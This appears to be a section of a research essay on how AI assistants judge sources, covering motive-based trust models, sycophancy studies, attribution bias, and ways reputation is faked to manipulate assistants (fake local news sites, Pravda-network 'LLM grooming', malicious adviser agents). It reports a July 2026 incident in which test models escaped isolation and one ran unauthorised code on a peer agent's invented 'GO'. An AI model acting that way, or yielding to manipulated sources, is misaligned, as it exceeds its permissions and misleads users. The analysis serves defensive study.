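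Most of the errors involved fake or mislabelled images, so they are better evidence of how well models recognise pictures than of which sources they trust. The second round of questions is more informative about sources. Most of the models Full Fact asked had accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real, and all of those corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. In other cases, models kept repeating the error. A working paper by Morgan Wack and other researchers, described by Abu-Fadel, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

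A fact-check is the page that answers the question most directly, and may be the only one that explains the evidence, so reputation may not be why assistants rely on fact-checkers. Testing this would require publishing the same article under an unknown name and checking whether the assistants changed their answers as often.

Reputable sources can also mislead assistants. In June 2025, *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au carried a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, which rated the sites 75 and 100 out of 100, found that chatbots later presented the story as fact. A preference for highly rated outlets would have made this error more likely, and repetition across many sites would have made it worse.

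Questions about elections appear to be especially difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore seem to have failed only on bias or sourcing, and those results depend heavily on the graders' standards.

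### Stakes, reliability or fame?

Fame alone doesn't explain which sources models prefer. *The New England Journal of Medicine* did well elsewhere but not in computer vision, and Target and Walmart did not do equally well despite similar fame. Khan and colleagues also counted how often news outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. Fame still has some influence, since all 13 of the models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, even though the sources were imaginary.

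The preferences follow reliability more closely, but only roughly. Models' ratings of news sites correlate moderately with experts' ratings, and Song and colleagues found that agents tended to prefer sources whose items met users' requirements well. But the experts' ratings may themselves reflect reputation, and the models' preferences persist where they no longer help. Models seem to have learned mostly which sources have a good reputation on a given subject, as their training text describes it, with some adjustment for quality where training rewarded good choices.

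Language models show little sign of responding to reputational stakes as such. They gave random social media handles the same kind of advantage over unnamed sources as other named sources, though the handles' owners would have had almost nothing to lose. The preference for named sources is therefore weak evidence that the models consider whether anyone would suffer for a false claim. They also trusted imaginary newspapers, which had no reputation to lose, so they might also trust a partisan site made to look like a local newspaper.

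These experiments can't rule out an effect of stakes, because famous and reliable institutions usually have a lot to lose as well. A researcher could isolate the effect of stakes by describing two newspapers with the same circulation and record of accuracy, only one of which would have to pay a large penalty if its story about the water were false.

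## Do language models take a source's motives and costs into account?

To weight a source by its reputational stake, a model has to work out what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, what the speaker loses if it turns out to be false, and how much each should matter. A model could prefer newspapers to Reddit users without doing any of this, just because its training text contains more praise for newspapers.

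Models respond to a source's record when they are given it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed its answer more often as that percentage rose. Motives are harder to use because web pages rarely state them.

### Reasoning back from the advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener treats advice from somebody who may have something to gain. It starts with what the speaker wants:

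speaker's joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about themselves to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The speaker considers what a trusting listener would do after each possible piece of advice, and gives each piece with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward). The higher β is, the more consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding advice. The listener then compares how likely this speaker would be to give this advice if it were good and if it were bad.

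Suppose somebody recommends a water filter that will leave you $100 better off if it is good and $100 worse off if it is bad, and you think the two are equally likely. The speaker can say "buy" or "don't buy", expects you to do as they say, and may earn a commission if you buy. For a friend with a λ of 0.8 and no commission, recommending a good filter is worth $80 and recommending a bad one is worth −$80. If β is 0.025 per dollar, she will recommend 88% of good filters and 12% of bad ones, so her advice has a likelihood ratio of 7.4.

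| Who recommends the filter | Recommends it if good | Recommends it if bad | Likelihood ratio | Your belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8), no commission | 88% | 12% | 7.4 | 88% |
| Friend, $100 commission | 92% | 18% | 5.1 | 84% |
| Friend, $500 commission | 99% | 62% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2), no commission | 62% | 38% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Stranger, $100 commission | 92% | 82% | 1.1 | 53% |
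| Stranger who loses $100 if you buy | 18% | 8% | 2.4 | 71% |

A large enough commission makes a friend's advice about as weak as advice from a stranger with nothing to gain. The last row is a case of testimony against interest, where the stranger loses money by recommending the filter and so deserves more belief than a stranger who loses nothing. But if the stranger didn't care about you at all (λ = 0), the ratio would be 1 however much money the stranger lost, because the stranger would be equally reluctant to recommend good filters and bad ones.

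A reputational stake fits into the same model, although Wu and colleagues didn't test one. Suppose the stranger earns the $100 commission but expects to lose $150 in future sales if the filter is bad. That expected loss makes up for the stranger's lack of goodwill, so the stranger's advice deserves exactly as much weight as that of the friend with the same commission, and raises your belief to 84%.

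### From counting dots to watching advertisements

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments, each closer to ordinary use than the last. In the first, two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contained. The first player had easy images, and the second had hard ones with the same answers. The second player could then revise their estimate after seeing either advice from the first player or the first player's private answer, which the second had "spied". A rival has a reason to give bad advice but no reason to falsify a private answer.

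GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, and less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating. People had behaved similarly in an earlier version of the game, moving 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. When told to reason step by step, the models moved further, going more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

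The second experiment resembled the filter example. Ten language models judged recommended options in finance, property and medicine. The recommenders differed in how close they were to the listener and in what they would earn. The models also rated how trustworthy each recommender was and how attractive each incentive was. The researchers put each language model's ratings into the rational model to predict how much each recommendation should have influenced that language model.

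Four large models did well: Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their judgements correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with people's and at 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational model's predictions. Three models trained to reason at length before answering did worse, correlating at 0.64 to 0.86 with people and at 0.33 to 0.72 with the rational model. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.79 with the rational model when it received the advice itself, but at −0.14 when it took an assistant's usual role and helped a user who had received the advice.

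A high correlation with the rational model shows that a language model's judgments are consistent, but not that they are correct. A language model that treated every stranger as completely trustworthy could still score well if its judgments followed from that assumption. Each conversation also covered all 16 combinations of recommender and incentive, so it would have been fairly obvious what was changing.

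The third experiment used 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, the trustworthiness of the channel, and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model never exceeded 0.19 and averaged about 0.06.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and what the channel's intentions and incentives were. The average correlation rose to about 0.18. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.31, up from −0.01. Even then, the rational model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings. Long passages seemed to distract the models. In one version of the GPT-4o test with the extra sentence, the correlation was 0.39 for the shortest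 quarter of the passages and about zero for the longest quarter.

Some of the drop between the second and third experiments may be due to the material. Every channel had a sponsor, so the channels' incentives probably differed much less than those of the invented recommenders, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The passages also described the products, and a model might reasonably have based its rating on those descriptions. But neither explanation accounts for the improvement from a single extra sentence, which shows that the models could use information about motives better than they did by default.

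These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that older models were 31 to 74 percentage points more likely to commit to a moral position when researchers presented it as the model's own than when they attributed it to another AI. In five newer models, including GPT-5.4, the gap was 5 to 27 points. This suggests that the effects of attribution can shrink a lot within a year or two, but the experiment didn't test whether newer models judge motives better or worse.

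### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models as agents, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best of several online listings while avoiding scams, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent them suggestions under a hidden instruction either to help or to mislead.

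Without suggestions, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful suggestions raised this to 91%, and malicious ones lowered it to about 31%. Yet the agents could tell good suggestions from bad when the researchers asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they valued following malicious suggestions at −0.47 on average and helpful ones at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents understood the suggestions but trusted the adviser naively. Asking for a value may also have made the agents examine suggestions that they would otherwise have accepted without much thought.

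Warning the agents that the suggestions might be manipulative raised success under malicious advice by 18 percentage points. The researchers also built a "vigilance harness", a program that controls how the agent uses advice. It calls the model separately to extract the action the adviser recommends, to estimate that action's value without seeing the adviser's arguments, and to choose an action without any advice. The harness updates its estimate of how useful the adviser is, and follows the adviser over the agent's own choice only if that estimate is higher than the agent's usual success rate.

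This raised success under malicious advice by 36 points, to about 67%, but lowered it under helpful advice by 17 points, to about 74%. Both figures are close to the 71% that agents achieved alone, so the harness seems to have worked mainly by ignoring the adviser. Its formula is consistent with this. With the researchers' settings, λ starts at 0.5, and a first suggestion with a positive value v moves it to 0.5 + 0.25v². An agent that usually succeeds 70% of the time will therefore overrule its own choice only if v is above about 0.89. In the shopping and coding tasks, the agent received only one suggestion. Ignoring advice is reasonable for an agent that can usually solve the problem itself, but it would be useless for the question about the lead test, where the assistant is searching because it doesn't know the answer.

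Naive trust has already caused trouble outside experiments like this one. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. One had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. But when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

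The source may also be the user. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models in about 23,000 conversations. The user was right in some conversations and the model in others. The users insisted, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or named a textbook without giving reasons, none of which carried any risk for them.

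When the user was wrong, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in at most 25% of the time, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time. To see whether a model could tell correction from manipulation, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(rate of giving in when the user is right) − z(rate of giving in when the user is wrong)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that gave in to 84% of users who were right and 50% of those who were wrong would score about 1. A model that gave in to both equally often would score 0, however stubborn or agreeable it was. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9.

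Naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in to the user, and made DeepSeek and the Ministral models worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles should have done better. More forceful wording had little effect on most of the models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in, which is sensible because an anonymous user loses nothing by sounding certain.

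As with the harness, making models suspicious of everyone was easier than getting them to judge whom to believe. Basta and colleagues told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, Llama then gave in to 11% of those who were wrong, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. Llama did get somewhat better at telling the two apart, while GPT-6 Luna simply gave in less often to everyone.

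The models did better when they had more reliable evidence than the user's word. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke it 58 times, 45 of them after a user claimed authority.

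### Speaking out of character

A model that looks for a speaker's motives needs some idea of what the speaker would normally say, and that idea can become a stereotype. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with different sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

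Without a source, average agreement was usually above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

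Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as sharing their government's position, then judge the statement from that position. If so, the models may have been answering whether such a person would agree with the statement, rather than the question the researchers asked. In any case, it is a poor assumption. Plenty of Americans support public healthcare, and you can tell very little about people's commitments from their nationality.

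The theory of testimony against interest would suggest the opposite adjustment. Somebody in China who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may risk prosecution, and taking that risk is good evidence that they mean what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since people also take risks for mistaken beliefs, but it is no reason to agree with them less.

Loi looked for the same pattern with political parties, think tanks and campaign groups. In an exploratory audit of 26 conversations, mostly with German sources, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o scored a short argument from 0 to 1, usually first without a source and then attributed to each of six sources. An argument for keeping the debt brake, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, scored 0.65 both without a source and when attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister from the pro-business Free Democrats. It scored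 0.60 when attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the Social Democrats, and Sonnet 4's explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual support for public spending.

In another conversation, the model reasoned the other way. Its score for an argument for *reforming* the debt brake rose from 0.65 without a source to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Lindner, because his change of mind suggested that the economic problems were "severe enough to overcome ideological preferences". This is the right inference under the theory of testimony against interest, although Lindner hadn't made the argument and the model had no way to check what he would have lost by making it. In eight of the conversations, the scores didn't change.

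Sonnet 4 also described its own standards inconsistently. At the end of one conversation, it wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, regardless of who made it. At the end of another, in which its scores had varied by 0.40, it remarked on the importance of considering the source. The audit can't establish what caused the changes, because the model could usually see its earlier scores and may have adjusted each new one by comparison.

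### Two arguments and two letterheads

Loi's follow-up study fixed that problem by asking for each score in a separate request. Loi preregistered the study, publicly recording the plan before collecting the data. The study used six arguments, one on each side of three topics: American AI policy, the debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. Loi collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and from a separate evaluation system called Jev.

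Sol scored two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and College Republicans, a student organisation.

| Argument | Score under CODEPINK | Score under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the source's name depended on the argument that came with it. The gap between the two sources was 0.28 on one argument and 0.02 in the opposite direction on the other. If Sol had just preferred College Republicans by a fixed amount, they would have scored higher by that amount on both arguments. If the national-security argument had just been weaker, it would have scored lower by the same amount under both names. Even together, these explanations can't account for different gaps on the two arguments.

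Claude Sonnet 5 also gave a lower score to an argument for keeping the debt brake when it was attributed to the Greens' youth wing than when it was attributed to the Free Democrats' youth wing. Sonnet 4.5, Sol and Sonnet 5 each had effects above 0.05, the study's benchmark for size, on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below that benchmark on every pair Loi tested with them.

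The study didn't include scores for the same arguments without a named source, so it can't show whether Sol lowered its scores for CODEPINK, raised them for College Republicans, or did both. Loi also didn't separately vary how familiar, expert or believable the sources were. A mismatch between the source and the argument is the most natural explanation for Sol's scores, but it doesn't explain everything, because Sonnet 4.5 treated two sources on the *same* side of the debt-brake debate differently depending on the argument.

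The national-security argument didn't come from CODEPINK, so Sol's written evaluation was right to question the attribution. But a false attribution doesn't make an argument's reasoning any worse, and Sol had the whole argument to evaluate. For the same reason, Sonnet 4 shouldn't have scored the argument for reform higher just because Lindner's name was on it, unless the argument relied on facts that the reader had to take on his word.

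### Credit or suspicion?

In the explanations the researchers examined, models more often marked surprising statements down as out of character than credited the speaker for making them. Sonnet 4's treatment of Lindner is the clearest exception. The evidence is thin, since the researchers chose these explanations as illustrations, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its score. None of the experiments on political sources varied what the speaker would lose, so they can't show how models respond to a real loss. They show only that surprise by itself often seems to count against the speaker.

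Models do better when the conflict of interest is explicit. In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, the prompt stated who was speaking and what they would earn, and the large models adjusted much as people do. With the sponsored videos, the models had to work out the incentives from the passage, and they largely failed to use them. When the source is a politician or a campaign group, a model has to infer both the expected position and what the source would lose by departing from it. Inferring the position seems much easier for models than inferring the loss.

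That imbalance could do serious harm in the lead case. A water department normally says its water is safe, so an admission that the water failed is out of character. A model that considered only this mismatch might trust the admission less than an all-clear, even though the admission is much stronger evidence.

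## How can the signs of a good reputation be faked?

A language model has to infer a source's reputational stake from reputation proxies, such as a newspaper's name, web address and list of reporters, because it can't observe the readers who might cancel their subscriptions or the officials who might sue. Most of these proxies are text that anybody can copy. Suppose a company that sells water filters builds a website in the style of a local newspaper and announces on it that the town's water failed its lead test. The site may look much like a real newspaper to the model. But the company has no subscribers to lose, and if someone exposes the story, it can delete the site and start another.

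### When faking pays

Let C be the cost of copying a proxy, and V what the faker would gain if the assistant fully believed the claim. The model gives the proxy a weight w, which runs from 0 if it ignores the sign to 1 if the sign alone is enough to make it believe the page. Faking pays when

wV > C

If the filter company would earn an extra $1,000 and copying the look of a newspaper costs $300, faking pays once w passes 0.3.

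Faking a sign of good reputation costs some impostors more than others, so more of them will find it worthwhile if models give the sign more weight. Suppose 100 real newspapers carry a sign that 100 impostors could copy. Each impostor would gain $1,000 from being fully believed, and their costs of copying the sign are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000.

| Weight the model gives the sign (w) | Impostors who copy it | Share of pages with the sign that are genuine |
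|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 77% |
| 0.62 | 62 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 53% |

The last column shows how much trust the sign deserves, which matches the weight only at about 0.62. A model might have learned the sign's value from old text, written when every page with the sign was genuine. It would then start with a weight near 1, and almost half the pages it trusted would soon be fakes.

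If copying the sign costs nothing, all 100 impostors will copy it at any weight above 0, and it will no longer distinguish them from the newspapers. Like education in Spence's model, the sign has to cost impostors more than it costs honest sources. The risk of exposure can be part of that cost. If a faker would lose L with probability p, faking pays only when wV > C + pL. A filter company that published under its own name and had an even chance of losing $800 would profit from faking only if w were above 0.7.

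The gain from faking a good reputation also depends on how many assistants the fake works on. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences tended to rank sources similarly, so a single fake may work on several assistants.

### Newspapers in name only

Political groups have copied the look of local newspapers for years. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism (2022) describes Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites that claimed to be filling the gap left by closing newspapers. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 fake local news sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their responses.

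Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises a larger test that NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* in September 2026. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, and collected 168 answers. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of the answers, but identified a cited site as partisan in only one answer. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

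In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT cited the partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other five chatbots in between. With about 24 answers from each chatbot, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but chance could explain the differences among the rest. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, which may be because the left-leaning networks published much more during the period. Since NewsGuard built its questions around these sites, the citation rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. NewsGuard did not count errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's position correctly.

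NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product that would help with the problem its audit found. Its browser extension costs $4.95 a month, and in May 2026 the company announced that the extension would show NewsGuard's ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite.

Much of the checking doesn't require a rating. The Juneau Independent, a local newspaper, reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. It also found that The Alaska Independent had registered its website on May 30, 2026, a few months before the Senate election. An assistant that gives extra weight to local newspapers could look up a site's owner and age and mention them in its answer.

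Faking a newspaper now takes little time or money. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), an investigation first published by The Florida Trib, describes the South Florida Standard, a site whose editor and reporters were invented and given AI-generated portraits and biographies. The site used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. The founder of an online reputation firm in Philadelphia admitted running it and said he had built 17 such sites. He showed a reporter that he could make another in 15 minutes with a $10 domain name.

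By his own account, the experiment didn't work very well, because search engines could tell his sites from *The New York Times*. The 17 sites drew about 44,000 visitors in total. C was tiny, but the look of a newspaper seems to have earned very little weight. A low weight won't always protect an assistant, though. If faking costs $10 and could gain $1,000, any weight above 0.01 makes it worthwhile. The number of visitors also matters less than it used to, because a page that nobody visits can reach a large audience once an assistant repeats it.

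The reporters who exposed the site noticed that its staff had almost no professional history elsewhere. An assistant could check for this by searching for each writer's earlier work. Links from other sites are also harder to fake than a list of staff, because the faker has to persuade someone else to provide them. In March 2026 NewsGuard launched a service that uses AI-detection software and human analysts to flag more than 3,000 content farms.

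### Names that belong to somebody else

An impostor can also copy a particular outlet. In a Russian campaign called Doppelganger, operators built replicas of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and other news sites at slightly altered web addresses. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains in September 2024. A famous newspaper's name makes a false story more persuasive, but if readers learn the story is false, they may blame the newspaper, which puts its reputation at stake rather than the impostor's.

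Language models may be vulnerable to impostors because they recognise outlets by how their names look. Khan and colleagues, who warn of this risk, found that models usually treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if the spellings were similar. Models can also fail to recognise a genuine account. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown its full name, but in only 53% when shown its handle on X. The best defence is to have an ordinary program, rather than the model, check the address character by character against a list of the outlet's real ones.

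Impersonation became easier on Twitter, now X, in November 2022, when the company began selling its blue tick for $8 a month. Previously, the tick went to accounts whose identity Twitter had checked. Within days of the change, somebody posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. A NewsGuard analysis found that accounts with blue ticks produced 74% of X's most viral false or unsubstantiated claims about the Israel-Hamas war. This shows that the tick is a poor filter, but not that accounts with ticks are less accurate than others, because they may also produce most of the viral posts that are true. An assistant needs to know when somebody posted a claim and what the tick meant then, and its training text will include years when the tick was good evidence of identity.

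### Bought and rented reputations

A faker can sometimes buy a respected name instead of imitating one. The *Ashland Daily Tidings* served a small city in Oregon from the 1870s until it closed. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in 2024 that its website had reappeared with AI-written articles under the names of real journalists, including a British writer who had nothing to do with it. The site's name and age suggested more than a century of local reporting, but the people who had done that reporting were gone. The administrators of another site, the South Florida Standard, told The Florida Trib that they planned to build up its standing with search engines and then sell it to a domain investor.

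The buyer of an old publication can use its reputation to spread a few valuable lies, much like a source that earns trust in order to abuse it, but without the years of honest work. Nobody appears to have counted how often assistants cite such sites. A partial defence is to treat a change of owner as the end of the old track record. Domain registrations and archived copies of the site often show roughly when ownership changed, and a long silence followed by a burst of articles on unrelated subjects is a good reason to check.

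Approved lists also make old names more valuable. NewsGuard's chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. A new $10 website can't get onto such a list quickly. But if an assistant believes every site on the list, w is close to 1, and a dishonest buyer could afford to pay almost V for a listed site. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to track sales of the sites as well as their content.

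Renting space on a respected site costs less than buying the site. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of invented writers, with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles, and it ended the partnership. A domain rating gives such a review the same score as the magazine's own reporting. But a bad review puts the magazine's reputation at risk more than the supplier's, because few readers will hear of the supplier.

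Google calls one version of this practice "site reputation abuse", in which a site hosts outsiders' pages to take advantage of its own search ranking. It announced a policy against this in March 2024. The policy may also apply to legitimate business, and in November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was using it to demote news publishers unfairly. An assistant can take a milder approach by looking for a "sponsored" or "partner" label and for a named member of staff, and giving a supplied page the weight its supplier deserves. Pages without such labels are harder to judge, and there don't seem to be any published figures on how often assistants cite them.

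### Polls, foundations and other official formats

Some formats have authority because real examples are expensive to produce. A good opinion poll requires hundreds of interviews, but someone can invent a table of results in minutes. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that a poll from a firm called Median showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading a rival by nearly 12 points. Bass cited it in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post when the poll turned out to be fake. A 21-year-old graduate told *The Guardian* that he was behind the operation. Axios adds that prediction markets, where people bet on elections, give forgers another way to profit, which raises V.

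This is a single case in which a human politician was fooled, so it doesn't show how often assistants would be. But the experiments with endorsements from physicians suggest that assistants have a similar weakness. It's better for an assistant to check whether the firm has published polls on earlier elections, and compare them with the results, than to rely on how the table looks. The firm should also name its client and publish its questions.

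An organization can also use its name to imitate the authority of charities and investigators. The Foundation to Battle Injustice sounds like a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, set it up, and the European Union has sanctioned it. Euronews (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.2, a small French model from 2025, supported a pro-Kremlin claim about President Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency dealings and cited the foundation's supposed months-long investigation. Checking the public sanctions list would have helped. More generally, an assistant should confirm a credential with whoever issued it, because the faker controls only the page where the credential appears.

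### Flooding the web

When many sites report the same thing, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. A Russian network of sites called Pravda seems designed to create this impression. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a description of a European language model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. It published over 3.6 million articles that year. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which had the report first, says that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. This tactic became known as LLM grooming.

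Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly without endorsing what the sites said. They argue that the citations came from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

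Their best evidence is which questions produced the citations. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that respected outlets had debunked. None of the 34 answers that cited Pravda were about those, though about eight would have been if citations had been spread evenly. Fourteen came from the narrow questions that NewsGuard had used, and 20 from questions that Alyukov and colleagues wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. So the network's millions of articles didn't seem to get it cited on subjects that others had covered well.

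The two tests' results are closer than their headlines suggest. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's stories, which isn't far from the 8% in the other test. The results differ much more on how often the chatbots repeated the falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. Their own study also has a small sample of questions and products, since it repeated the same 13 questions many times and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

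Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that the two explanations are compatible, since propaganda works best where there is nothing else to read. A propagandist who invents a secret laboratory also creates a data void, because honest outlets have had no reason to write about it. Lawfare similarly describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and optimise their stories for search engines. Researchers could still test the explanations against each other by varying the number of sites that carry a harmless invented claim. If volume matters, a claim on a hundred sites should sway assistants more than a claim on one, whereas one page should be enough if only the gap matters. The repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues measured suggests that extra copies would have some effect, at least in older models.

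A third investigation found that the Pravda network played only a small part. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. Some propaganda came through other sites. For instance, alongside legitimate sources, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article from the Russian state outlet RT. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources 11% of the time when asked neutral questions, and 24% of the time when told to provide evidence for a pro-Russian view.

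These audits mainly tested what chatbots found and cited. There is stronger evidence that repeated text can also affect a model during training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large training collection matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese about the country's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

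This shows that a fairly small amount of text can shift a model's tone, but not that the Pravda network has done so. State media differ from a network of anonymous sites, and text added in extra training at the end probably has more effect than the same text mixed into trillions of other words. Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media more often than older ones do, but a model can memorise a slogan without treating it as true.

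Reputable publishers may be creating some of the gaps themselves. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that, among English training pages from state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise depends on how one classifies the outlets, but an older classification still shows a rise from 33% to 82%. The recent jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but nearly 18% of those in Uyghur, where a model has far less other text to learn from.

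Li and colleagues also gave four older models state media before asking them about disputed territories. The models then agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 comparisons and more often in 2. With articles from all the countries claiming a territory, the models' answers varied less between languages than with articles from only one, but were no more accurate.

Developers can remove known propaganda before training, as the makers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network and other sanctioned domains. This filtering misses copies reposted on unfamiliar sites. For live searches, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn when they find little reliable material and pass the warning to chatbots. If every report of a laboratory comes from the same network, an assistant should tell the user that no independent source has confirmed the story. The University of Technology Sydney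 (UTS, 2025) points out that groomed behaviour may change when models do, so a defence that works for one version of a model needs testing on the next.

### Marketing to AI assistants

Even companies that would never fake a newspaper want assistants to recommend their products. Generative engine optimisation, the business of getting a company or its pages into AI answers, is a rapidly growing industry, according to Euronews. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. If a model gives a page more weight because of its presentation while the facts stay the same, the model is responding to something other than reliability.

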